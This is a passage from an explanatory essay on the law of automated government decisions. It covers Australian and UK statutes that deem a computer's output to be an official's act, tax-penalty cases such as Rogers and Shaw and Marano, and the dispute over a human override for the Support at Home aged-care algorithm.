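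The incentive would be a serious problem, but *Pintarich* probably didn't create it. Ng et al. read the majority as ruling on what "decision" means in the review statute, but the majority said that cases about that statute were of limited help, if any, because the question was whether the office had used its power to cancel interest. Justice Kerr agreed with them on this. Huggins makes the criticism more carefully. She accepts that the majority framed their ruling narrowly, but argues that they set a broader precedent by adopting a general statement about decisions. Later courts could read the ruling that way.

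David Tan is less committed to the dissent. His article on what he calls the Thought Problem sets out three ways to deal with it, according to the abstract reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). His "manifestation principle" is close to Justice Kerr's test, but depends on whether outsiders would take the agency's conduct for the product of a thinking person. A letter that openly stated that a computer had decided might meet Justice Kerr's test but not Tan's. The "implementation principle" makes the people who introduced an algorithm responsible for it. Tan tentatively prefers a principle of "equivalent treatment", under which the law treats an algorithm like a human who reasoned in a similar way. The law would then treat the program that only compared Pike's savings with $5,000 like a clerk who did the same. Pike would have a decision to challenge and a good argument that it was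 unlawful.

In a Canadian tax case, the agency had refused a request orally. Mondaq's *When an Oral CRA Refusal Becomes a Reviewable Administrative Decision* explains that informal communications can be reviewable when they reflect "a genuine exercise of discretion". Like Justice Kerr, the Canadian court did not insist on a particular form. But requiring a genuine exercise of discretion is closer to the majority's test, and a refusal made without considering the request might not meet that requirement.

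Some tax practitioners wanted the outcome the dissent reached without relying on its reasoning. The Tax Institute's writer thought the tax office should treat itself as bound by its own communications in such circumstances. Section 8AAG was probably broad enough to allow that, but taxpayers would have to depend on the office being willing, and in Pintarich's case it was not.

The dissent may also do less for people facing full automation than its supporters hope. Justice Kerr relied repeatedly on Celantano's authority to cancel the interest. A program has no authority of its own, so unless a statute supplies some, an agency could argue that its program is closer to the dog catcher than to Celantano. Justice Kerr's example of a computer deciding for an agency was section 66 of the *Business Names Registration Act 2011*, in which Parliament had provided that the program's decisions count as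 those of the corporate regulator.

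## The view that Parliament should treat the computer's output as the official's act

The judges in *Pintarich* had to work out whether a computer-generated letter could be a decision, because no statute covered the question. Many government lawyers think one should. If Parliament provides that a program's output counts as the Secretary's decision, nobody has to ask what an officer had concluded before the letter went out.

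### What goes into a deeming clause

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the Australian government's bills, has guidance for agencies that want such a clause. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (November 2025) starts from the position that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision.

The first part of a clause supplies that authority. Under section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, the Minister "may arrange for the use, under the Secretary's control, of computer programs" wherever the Minister may or must take administrative action under that part of the Act. Here the Minister arranges for the program and the Secretary controls it, though OPC notes that a single official very often does both. The Secretary controls the system rather than individual cases, and can have a program rewritten or switched off without ever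 hearing of Joan Pike, the fictional claimant whose benefit it refused.

The clause also has to identify which powers the program may use. OPC advises agencies to list them and to consider leaving some out, such as the power to review other decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found that most clauses call the technology a "computer program", but the passports law refers to "methods (including technologies)" and one section of the business names law to "processes to assist decision making". Most systems now in use follow fixed rules, but the phrase "computer program" does not obviously exclude one that has learned its rules from past cases.

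Attributing the computer's output to an official creates the legal fiction, as section 6A of the social security law does for the Secretary. OPC insists that the nominee always be a natural person, meaning a human being, but its list of usual nominees includes "the entity itself" where an agency is a legal person in its own right. The business names law, for example, treats the program's decisions as those of the corporate regulator.

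Newer clauses add safeguards. OPC expects a substitution power, which lets the responsible official replace the computer's decision with a better one. It also considers it good practice to require the agency to tell each person that an automated system made the decision. This notice partly undoes the fiction, because the person learns that the Secretary did not really make the decision. A 2024 law on text-message sender names requires the chair of the communications regulator to publish the fact that an automation arrangement exists and the provisions it covers.

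Finally, whoever arranges for the system must usually take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a natural person could validly make. This condition is stricter than it looks, because a natural person often can't validly decide without first forming a view of the case.

Britain's social security law treats the decision as the computer's and makes an officer responsible only for operating the computer. Its section on the *Use of computers* also lets a computer make a decision that a contractor may make, if the contractor is responsible for that computer. The person closest to Pike's refusal could therefore be an employee of a private company whose job is to keep the computer running.

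### From one clause to 46

Australia had deeming clauses before it had much official thinking about them. Parliament added section 6A to the social security law through an amending Act that became law in June 2001 and has debt recovery in its title. The Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, did not publish its report on automated decisions until November 2004.

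The council was sympathetic to automation. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the council found that modern legislation was so complex that officials were likely to make mistakes. Parliament kept amending the rules, different versions applied to different cases, and staff left before they had learned them. A computer could apply the right version each time. But CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software* reported that the council also recommended that humans should ultimately keep control of decisions and responsibility for them.

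A deeming clause meets the second half of that recommendation on paper, because it always makes someone responsible. Whether it meets the first half depends on what "control" means, since an official may control a program but not what happens to a particular claimant.

The report's 27 principles became the basis of a 2007 practical guide for agencies, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman has since updated. Senate committees still rely on the report when they examine new clauses. Parliament has added these clauses one statute at a time, in areas including migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements, and the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 in 2024. Some only authorise the use of a computer, while others include more safeguards.

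Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) complain that parliament added these clauses "ad hoc", in many cases with no safeguards, and they want the government to audit all of them. Their paper, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, is a submission to a Senate committee from the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute. The royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful welfare debt scheme, made a similar criticism in 2023, and the government began work on a common framework.

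Progress has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised consultation responses but did not propose a law. In November 2025 OPC described framework legislation as under development, with standard provisions that other statutes could switch on. The March 2026 version of OPC's guidance no longer mentions the framework and omits most of the detailed drafting advice. It keeps the rule about nominating a natural person, and tells agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a clause.

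### What its supporters say for it

OPC bases that rule on "the accountability requirements of administrative law and Commonwealth legal policy". It seems to reason that powers come with duties that a computer can't perform, such as giving reasons or appearing in court, so a person has to be available to answer when a claimant, a judge or a senator asks about a decision.

The clause also gives review bodies a decision to review. With section 6A in place, the department could hardly rely on *Pintarich* to argue that nobody had decided Pike's claim, because the Act defines the output as a decision and specifies who made it. In the Attorney-General's Department's survey, which had only 20 respondents, 90 per cent thought it very important to be able to ask for a review of an automated decision.

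Even with such a clause, it can be unclear who made a decision or who should review it. The law firm Hall & Wilcox, in *Automated decision-making*, describes a 2024 bill that gave Australia's new review tribunal a "fall-back" definition of the decision-maker, for cases such as automated ones where it's unclear who decided. OPC raises a problem with statutes that have a senior official personally review what junior officials have done. If a computer's refusal already counts as the senior official's own decision, it is not obvious who should review it.

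The remaining argument is about volume. The Attorney-General's Department points out that a well-designed system can make large numbers of decisions faster and more consistently than people can, and that delay also harms applicants. An agency that processes millions of cases can't leave every one open to the objection that no official took part. That objection proved expensive for British tax officials.

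### Mr or Ms C.T. Services

Khan Properties Ltd filed its company tax return about six weeks late in 2017, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, sent it a penalty. The company appealed, blaming a delay at its accountants. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, focused more on who had imposed the penalty.

Section 100 of the *Taxes Management Act 1970* allowed "an officer of the Board" to impose a penalty of whatever amount "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) describes a penalty notice that contained the words "I attach" but came from "HMRC CT Services". The judge, Richard Thomas, held that the section required a "flesh and blood human being who is an officer of HMRC". Ross Martin's summary for accountants, *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*, quotes the judge's observation that the notice had no name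 on it.

He accepted that an officer could decide on a penalty and leave a computer to carry out the instructions. But HMRC's manual showed that the system issued these penalties automatically, so there was no sign of an officer at the start of the process.

HMRC lost again the next year in the First-tier Tribunal's *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018). It had charged an employment agency £1,750 in penalties for three late returns. The judge, Nigel Popplewell, asked HMRC to name the officer who had determined the penalties and to explain how and when they had done so. HMRC asked for more time because the question "goes to the heart of how penalties are issued". It eventually replied that it could not name anyone and that its computer had issued the penalties automatically. The judge allowed the appeal.

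HMRC's position was even weaker because it had argued in an earlier case, *Donaldson*, that penalties under section 100 need a decision by an authorised officer. It had made that argument to show that a differently worded penalty didn't need one.

In *Expion*, an officer might also have exercised judgment over the amount of the penalties. The statute allowed an initial penalty of up to £3,000. HMRC charged £250 for a first late return, £500 for a second and £1,000 for a third. Someone must once have thought that scale reasonable, but nobody had considered whether a total of £1,750 was right for this company.

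### The officers who wrote the criteria

The challenges then spread from penalties to the notices to file a tax return. People in the UK have to file a personal return only if they receive a notice "by an officer of the Board" under section 8 of the same Act. Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw both filed late, but in 2018 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled their penalties because HMRC had not shown that a particular officer gave them notice to file. HMRC sends these notices in bulk, so the same flaw could have affected many taxpayers.

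HMRC appealed and won. In *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal held that a notice to file a tax return needs an HMRC officer's authority, but the officer need not be named in it or sign it. A police constable, for example, could not authorise one.

Four HMRC officers gave evidence about the process. A team of officers wrote the criteria for deciding who should file and kept them up to date. A computer searched the database for people who met the criteria, other officers checked a sample of 200 cases, and a contractor called Communisis posted the paper notices. The tribunal found that officers had authorised each resulting notice by deciding the criteria. The law did not require them "personally to place stamped letters in post-boxes".

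The tribunal found that officers really had acted, some time earlier and without knowing who Rogers and Shaw were, so it did not need a legal fiction. This solution has two limits. The notices only told people to file a return, so the case did not settle whether officers who write criteria also hold the "opinion" that section 100 requires about a penalty. HMRC also had to prove its process with witnesses, and would have to do so again whenever a taxpayer disputed the point.

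### Section 103

The government announced that it would change the law before the Upper Tribunal heard that appeal. On 31 October 2019, HMRC published a technical note saying that its use of automation was lawful but that legislation would provide certainty. A passage that the Court of Appeal later quoted in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) said that individual decisions in routine cases would be "impractical, resource intensive, or simply unnecessary".

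The result was section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, headed *HMRC: exercise of officer functions*. HMRC may now do anything an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The act has the same effect as if an officer had done it, or an officer of a particular kind where the law requires one. The section lists examples, including notices to file and penalties under section 100.

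Parliament also provided that the section "is treated as always having been in force". The only exception was for taxpayers who already had a court or tribunal ruling, made before 11 March 2020 and not overturned, that an act was ineffective because no officer had done it. Anyone still waiting for a ruling could no longer rely on that argument. The technical note had proposed an earlier cut-off, the day of the announcement, so Parliament was slightly more generous than HMRC had planned.

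Jesse Norman, a Treasury minister, gave two accounts of the change that are hard to reconcile. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC: exercise of officer functions* (2020), he called it "a technical measure" that would "merely clarify legislation", but he also told the committee that backdating the section would protect more than £100 billion in tax already collected. A government sure of the old law would not have had £100 billion at risk. It may have thought that it would probably win in the courts, but that losing would cost too much to take the chance.

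That September, tax lawyers at the law firm Travers Smith (2020) called it "draconian" to extinguish appeals that taxpayers had started before the announcement. They accepted that the practical effect might be small, since *Rogers and Shaw* had by then been decided in HMRC's favour. Peter Marano's case later showed that the effect on some taxpayers was not small.

### Marano

Marano did not file a tax return for 2012–13. HMRC eventually assessed him for £5,744,219 in tax, and the penalties for late filing came to nearly £600,000. He appealed and required HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved in both the notice to file and the penalties.

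HMRC produced a microfiche record and some extracts from its computer system. The First-tier Tribunal thought this was enough. It reasoned that HMRC staff must have programmed the computer, because the alternatives were that outsiders had hacked it or that in 2013 it was under the control of "some sort of artificial intelligence". The Upper Tribunal called this inference speculation. HMRC had offered no evidence about who set the criteria, or even about whose computers had sent the documents. HMRC had called witnesses on these points in *Rogers and Shaw*.

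So Marano would have won under the old law. He lost because of section 103, which Parliament enacted three months after his defeat at the first hearing and about seven years after the notice went out.

His lawyers argued that the section only let officers use computers for administrative work, so HMRC still had to prove that an officer had made the underlying decision. The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected this. Lady Justice Asplin held that "HMRC" in the section means the department itself, because the section would achieve almost nothing if the word meant only the officers and the commissioners who lead them. She also pointed to the exception for people who had already won, which would have been unnecessary if HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement. HMRC only had to show that the notice came from the department, which Marano did not dispute.

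The court did not decide whether the section would allow "a fully automated process in which there is no human involvement". Both sides agreed that HMRC's computers did not make decisions themselves, and Lady Justice Asplin added that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". In the commentary *Q&A*, the tax consultant Whiscombe (2024) concludes that Parliament would have to change the law again before HMRC could let AI make decisions. Four years earlier, Travers Smith had read the section as broad enough to let HMRC expand its use of AI.

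The court's remark supports Whiscombe's view, but it is weaker authority than he suggests. The court did not need it to decide the appeal and did not explain where automation stops and artificial intelligence starts. The section's wording, "a computer or otherwise", does not distinguish between the two.

Section 103 also differs from the clauses OPC recommends because it doesn't nominate anyone. Before 2020 a taxpayer could at least ask which officer was responsible, but now the responsibility lies with HMRC rather than a particular officer.

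| Clause | Whose act is it? | What is left for a person to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian social security law, section 6A (2001) | The Secretary's | Arrange for the program and control it |
| UK Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | The Secretary of State's, made by a computer | Be responsible for operating the computer |
| UK Finance Act 2020, section 103 | HMRC's, as a body | Nothing that the section specifies |

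### Does a deemed act come with a deemed opinion?

A deeming clause works best where a power depends only on facts. For example, the UK penalty for filing a personal tax return late is £100. If the return is late and the clause treats the computer's notice as HMRC's, the requirements for the penalty are met. Most of Marano's penalties were of this kind because Parliament had fixed the amounts or the method of calculating them.

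Other powers depend on what somebody thinks, such as an officer's opinion about a section 100 penalty or an Australian official's satisfaction that a claimant is in hardship. If a program exercises one of these powers and a clause attributes the result to the Secretary, the statute makes the Secretary the actor, but it is much less clear that it also supplies the opinion the power requires.

On a narrow reading, a provision that treats an output as the Secretary's decision does not expressly treat the Secretary as having been satisfied of anything. Pike could then challenge her refusal on the ground that nobody had formed the view that the Act requires. Australian drafters can cover both the decision and the state of mind behind it, as they did for delegates in the Acts Interpretation Act.

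Brennan and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They describe a 2026 bill on disability insurance that would expressly allow a program to do things that involve "a state of mind being formed", and they know of no precedent for this in Australian law. If Parliament needs those words now, the 46 older clauses, which lack them, may not have had that effect. But drafters often spell out what was already implied, so the inference is not strong.

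On a broad reading, a law that treats a computer's output as the official's act also treats the official as having formed any opinion the act requires. The National Health Act lets the Minister use programs for *any* purpose for which the Minister may act under the relevant part. If a person still had to be satisfied each time, the clause would be useless for every power that depends on satisfaction. Courts try not to read statutes in a way that makes them pointless, which is partly why Marano lost.

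Section 103 is the best evidence for the broad reading, because it expressly mentions penalties under section 100. Parliament knew that the tribunals had cancelled such penalties because no officer had imposed them, and it provided that HMRC could impose them by computer with the same effect. It is hard to see what that could mean if a penalty still failed because no officer had held an opinion about the amount. *Marano* does not settle the point, because the penalties in that case came under a different statute, which required no opinion.

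Even so, the broad reading is hard to apply to some tax powers. HMRC can reopen a past year if an officer "discovers" that someone has paid too little. In *Zzaman* (2025), a tribunal explained that this involves a subjective test of the officer's state of mind as well as an objective test. Travers Smith found discovery "difficult to square" with artificial intelligence. The conclusion must have newly appeared to the officer, and the firm suggested that a computer might discover something only on the day it processes the data. A court could perhaps treat HMRC as having made a discovery when its computer flagged a return, but it would then have to decide what the subjective test applied to.

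The narrow reading also causes a problem when a benefit is payable only if the Secretary is satisfied of hardship. A program that can't be satisfied of anything could never validly grant the benefit. Its refusals would look legally safer, because the Secretary was not satisfied. But the Secretary probably also has a duty to consider the claim, which would make a refusal without any consideration just as defective. The defect would then lie in the failure to consider the claim, and a court would have to decide what counts as consideration by a computer.

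For clauses like section 6A, the narrow reading fits the words better. On that reading, the clause would still cover many decisions, since age, residence and bank balances don't depend on anyone's opinion. For section 100 penalties in the UK, the case for the broad reading is strong because Parliament addressed those penalties specifically.

Legislators have mostly asked instead which powers a computer should have. According to OPC, the Senate's scrutiny committees want to know whether any of the decisions are discretionary or require evaluation. They generally expect the Act itself to list the decisions a program may make, rather than leaving the list to later regulations. In the British debate, Alison Thewliss of the Scottish National Party passed on a request from the Institute for Fiscal Studies' Tax Law Review Committee. According to TheyWorkForYou, the committee wanted an assurance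 that HMRC would not automate discretionary decisions, especially on penalties, without consultation and new safeguards. Travers Smith quotes Norman as saying that in a society under the rule of law "we want as little discretion as possible to be exercised".

Travers Smith replied that a fair penalty has to take account of the taxpayer's circumstances, and believed that HMRC did not yet automate penalties whose amount was discretionary. *Expion* suggests that HMRC had already done so, in a sense, by replacing its discretion to set a penalty of up to £3,000 with a fixed scale.

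OPC's 2025 guidance suggested that, to supply the missing state of mind, agencies might need procedures setting out when the usual decision-maker "would always be satisfied, or not satisfied" about something. The program could then apply those procedures, and the state of mind would be a real person's, formed in advance about a type of case. The 2026 version drops the suggestion without explanation. An agency that wants to automate a power of this kind must now ask the Attorney-General's Department for advice.

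## The view that a person must be able to change the outcome

A deeming clause makes the Secretary responsible for a program's refusal, but doesn't by itself let anyone reverse the refusal. Australian drafters now expect to add a substitution power for that purpose. Some ombudsmen, politicians and regulators think this power matters more than the attribution. They argue that naming an official achieves little unless someone has the authority to depart from the output, enough time, and enough information to notice that something is wrong.

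### A discretion that exists only on paper

The NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government in New South Wales, set out the legal argument in *The new machinery of government* (2021). People in financial hardship had complained that Revenue NSW, which collects the state's fines, was emptying their bank accounts. The statute provided that the agency "may" order a bank to hand over a debtor's money, which left it free not to, but a computer was selecting the accounts and issuing the orders.

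The Ombudsman reasoned that parliament grants a discretion because it wants someone to exercise it. If an agency's system prevents this in practice, the agency is acting inconsistently with the statute, even if an official is in charge on paper. This reasoning extends the rule against fettering discretion from policies to software. Revenue NSW later had an officer approve the computer's selections in batches, and the Ombudsman questioned whether that was enough.

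In a federal example, a computer kept cancelling job seekers' payments after the law changed in 2022. The error lasted more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The responsible agencies accepted all seven recommendations announced in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

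The argument works only where a statute gives officials discretion. A statute can also withhold it, as in the aged-care case that has made human override a political issue in Australia.

### The delegate who can't disagree

Support at Home is a national program that pays for nursing, cleaning and other help for older people in their own homes. Since it began on 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much funding each new applicant gets.

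Many people take part in the process. A trained assessor questions the applicant, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm converts the answers into a classification, which sets the level of funding. Another converts them into a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits. An assessment delegate, who has not met the applicant, then checks the record and signs off on the result.

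The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show how officials described the delegate's job. Under the Act, the delegate is responsible for deciding the classification but must follow the methods that the rules prescribe. A manual released just before the program began allowed staff to override the tool's recommendation for certain short-term programs and for residential care, but said they "should not use the override function" to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. The department's talking points presented this as guidance to help delegates "exercise their delegated powers".

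At a Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what those powers were. "They can't change it, but they're the decision maker," he said, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, answered that the delegate checks whether assessors have filled in the tool as their training requires. She said the decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the data accurately represents the person.

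On that account, the delegate's signature confirms the inputs but not that the result is sensible. A delegate who has concluded only that a form is accurate may not have reached any conclusion about how much help someone needs. The department could reply that the classification follows automatically from an accurate form, much as granting one polo organiser a permit meant refusing the other.

The assessor may also know something important that has no effect on the result. Assessors can type notes into free-text fields, and Atkinson said these help them write a support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose an applicant's daughter does all the lifting and is about to move overseas. If none of the standard questions covers this, the assessor can record it but can't make it count towards the funding.

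In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the presenter asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether an assessor's view ever differs from the algorithm's result. He said no, because a person always does the clinical assessment and the computer only applies the rules, which must be the same for everyone. His critics complain that the rules don't take account of everything relevant to a person's care, which would make his answer incomplete.

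The NSW Ombudsman's argument doesn't help these applicants much. A delegate who follows a method that the legislation makes compulsory isn't fettering a discretion, because the legislation gives the delegate no discretion over the method. The case for an override here is mainly about what the law should be.

### What 800 requests for review can show

An applicant who disagrees with the result can ask the department for an internal review, which may take up to 90 days. *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party, cites evidence that the department had received 414 requests by 23 January 2026 and resolved two of them. By March there had been about 800 requests. The Medical Republic reports that the department had completed 181 of these and reached a different decision in 24. By June the total had passed 1,000, according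 to AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt*.

Rae pointed out that the 800 requests were less than half of one per cent of about 180,000 assessments. But the proportion of people who ask for a review is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong. Many applicants are frail, some will not know what level they should have received, and others may decide that three months is too long to wait. The 24 changed decisions are about 13 per cent of completed reviews, which is much less reassuring, though people who request a review probably have stronger grounds for complaint than most.

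Even the reviews don't really test the algorithm. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), a policy paper, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney explained that reviewers can't make the decision themselves and can only reassess the person and enter the answers in the tool again. A review can therefore correct a bad assessment, but if the assessment was correct and the result was still unsuitable, the algorithm will probably produce the same result again.

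The results were also not independently checked before the program began. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that an outside organisation had looked at the data used to train the algorithm, but no aged-care professional had audited the outcomes. The department often mentions the size of its 2023 trial, which collected 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed that data for the department. In its report, which is among the released documents, it said that the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker was "an important consideration" in its opinion, and that whether the system was good enough to do without one was outside its scope.

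The government faced that question when it decided, in the 2024–25 budget process, to remove the override. Officials told the Senate that the override had been available in an earlier trial, but they could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

### A retreat, and an Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In the Senate, the opposition, the Greens and Pocock passed a bill to restore the override. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. It would also let people assessed since November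 2025 seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026).

Labor, the governing party, voted against the bill, and AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reported that the bill would therefore not pass parliament. But Rae conceded that the government would allow reviews in extenuating circumstances. He also told parliament that the system contained no artificial intelligence. That may be correct, but a delegate who must accept the result of a fixed formula is in the same position as one who must accept a neural network's.

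Minister Rae's concession was narrow. He said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that he expected assessment organisations to start the process in "a very small number of cases" where the tool did not capture a complex set of conditions. Liao wrote in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that this was not a full human override.

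The Ombudsman's main finding, reported on 26 October, was that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision in such cases, or when the result was not in the older person's best interests.

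The report also said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, nearly a year after the program began, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results. A lack of transparency would make an override less useful, because a delegate who can't see why the tool assigned level 3 will find it harder to explain why it should have been level 4.

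The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so there is still no good estimate of how many people an override would help. Aged Care Insite reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, which are enough to show that a problem exists but not how large it is.

The department "noted" the recommendation, which in government usually means it has not agreed. The review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In late November a Senate committee's interim report also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

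### Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney MP introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which would apply to the whole federal government. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and give people a fast right to review. The bill would also create a public register of automated systems.

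Her policy paper, on which she based the bill, says that for high-risk uses the law should require a person to check the automated decision and allow that person to override it. A use could be high-risk because it significantly affects someone's rights (as cancelling a welfare payment does), because the decision is complex, or because there is little human oversight. The paper also says an external reviewer should be able to make the decision again manually. This would prevent a successful review from only sending someone back to the same tool.

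Chaney's proposal would change what attribution means. Section 6A doesn't require anyone to look at individual cases, but under the proposal someone would have to look at the high-risk ones. The refusal of hardship payments to Joan Pike, the fictional machinist, would very likely count as high-risk, so a person would have to check it and could take account of the builder's invoice.

However, a duty to check is easier to write than to enforce. The clerk who clicked to accept Pike's refusal already had the power to disagree. Unless the department also gave clerks fewer files, Chaney's proposal might lead them to click through many more decisions without checking them.

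The bill is unlikely to pass without government support, because Chaney introduced it in the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her complaint that the government accepted the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations for a legal framework and a monitoring body but has not implemented them. She regards the aged-care concession as "damage control" because it covers only "clearly incorrect" results and does not apply to other agencies.

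### When does a human count?

European law has dealt with a related problem for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm HSF Kramer lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. National law can also authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so an EU country's parliament could still enact something like a deeming clause.

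The word "solely" could let organizations avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the computer produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information and argued that only the lenders made decisions.

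The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender had made a decision. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it, and SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to.

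This is the reverse of a deeming clause, because the court treated the computer's score as the decision even though a human refused the loan. The same reasoning, applied to Australian aged care, would treat the algorithm's classification as the decision and the delegate's signature as a formality.

It is hard to tell when a program influences an official too strongly. An official who accepts 98 per cent of a program's recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the program may be right 98 per cent of the time. This difficulty does not arise in the aged-care case, because the law requires the delegate to accept every recommendation.

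Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but new rules from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules treat a significant decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

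An organisation can now make most such decisions by computer. Leiu, in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, explains that the organisation must tell people about the automation, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer them human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, began consulting on draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary, human involvement counts only if the person has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. Approving a recommendation without considering it does not count. *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (Burges Salmon, 2026) notes that a statutory code of practice is due to follow. Ministers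 can also use regulations to change what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could relax the test.

The aged-care delegate would fail this test for lack of authority, despite having access to all the clinical notes. Pike's hurried clerk had the authority but would probably fail too, because the clerk never considered whether the recommendation was right. Both results would be the same whoever's name was on the letter.

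Many systems handle routine cases automatically and send only unusual ones to a person. Leiu thinks the legal question for these systems is whether a person can genuinely change the outcome, rather than how many cases people see. This test makes sense for the unusual cases. But if the system never flags a case, it is hard to see how a reviewer who doesn't know about it has been meaningfully involved.

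Summers (2025), in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, doubts that any yes-or-no test will work for long. A reviewer may lack the technical knowledge to understand the system or the time to use it properly, so their control may be uncertain. Summers, a researcher at the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, proposes that the amount of human involvement depend on how much empathy, judgement or discretion a decision needs. This fits the variety of government decisions better than a single threshold does, but it leaves an agency less sure whether it has complied.

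### Consistency and volume

The Australian government's main reply is that human discretion had already failed. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors assigned the highest level to 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages, but in some places they assigned it to as many as 60 per cent. About $4 billion had accumulated unspent, which Rae said could have paid for other people's care.

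The regional difference is good evidence of inconsistency, unless some regions had far sicker applicants. The $4 billion is weaker evidence, because people can also leave money unspent when they can't find anyone to provide the care. Listeners to Rae's interview in March complained of this, although he suspected they were talking about a different program.

Supporters of an override don't have to claim that people are better judges than computers. A writer for UTS (2026), a Sydney university, accepted that people aren't always better, but argued that the aged-care tool's failures were worse because people couldn't change its results. An override could be much narrower than the old discretion. The department could keep the algorithm's result as the starting point, require written reasons for any change, and compare how often different assessors make changes. If many of them changed the result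 for the same condition, that would suggest a fault in the rules.

The Senate's bill had a drawback that its supporters tended to overlook. Assessors could use it to raise a result that was too low, but apparently not to lower one that was too high. This helps the applicant being assessed, but if the budget is fixed, someone else waits longer. There is also a risk that overrides would go mostly to people with determined relatives, which was presumably one cause of the old inconsistency.

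The other reply is that nobody can examine millions of cases individually. This is a serious objection to human checks on notices to file a tax return, but a weak one in aged care, where the department already pays an assessor to spend hours with the applicant and pays a delegate to read the file. Letting the delegate disagree would add some work, but far less than putting a person into a process that had none.

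For fully automated systems, agencies could provide a human only when someone asks, as the UK's new rules do. Chaney concedes that this might produce a flood of reviews, and she would let agencies exclude some low-risk decisions. One of her constituents suggested making people qualify for an appeal so that the system isn't overloaded. The risk is that the people least able to ask for help would never reach a human. That risk may be acceptable for a fixed £100 penalty for a late tax return, but it is harder to accept for a decision about whether someone can get out of bed each morning.

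## The view that automated decisions should be named as such and the agency made answerable

Proposals for an override are meant to ensure that an official really decides. Some lawyers and legislators would instead stop treating routine automated decisions as an official's. They think the department should tell Joan Pike, the fictional claimant whose hardship payment was refused by a program, that a machine made the decision. They would also make the department itself answerable for choosing the machine, testing it and correcting its mistakes. Germany and Finland have put parts of this view into law. The argument for it starts with a criticism of human oversight.

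### How a human check can protect a bad system

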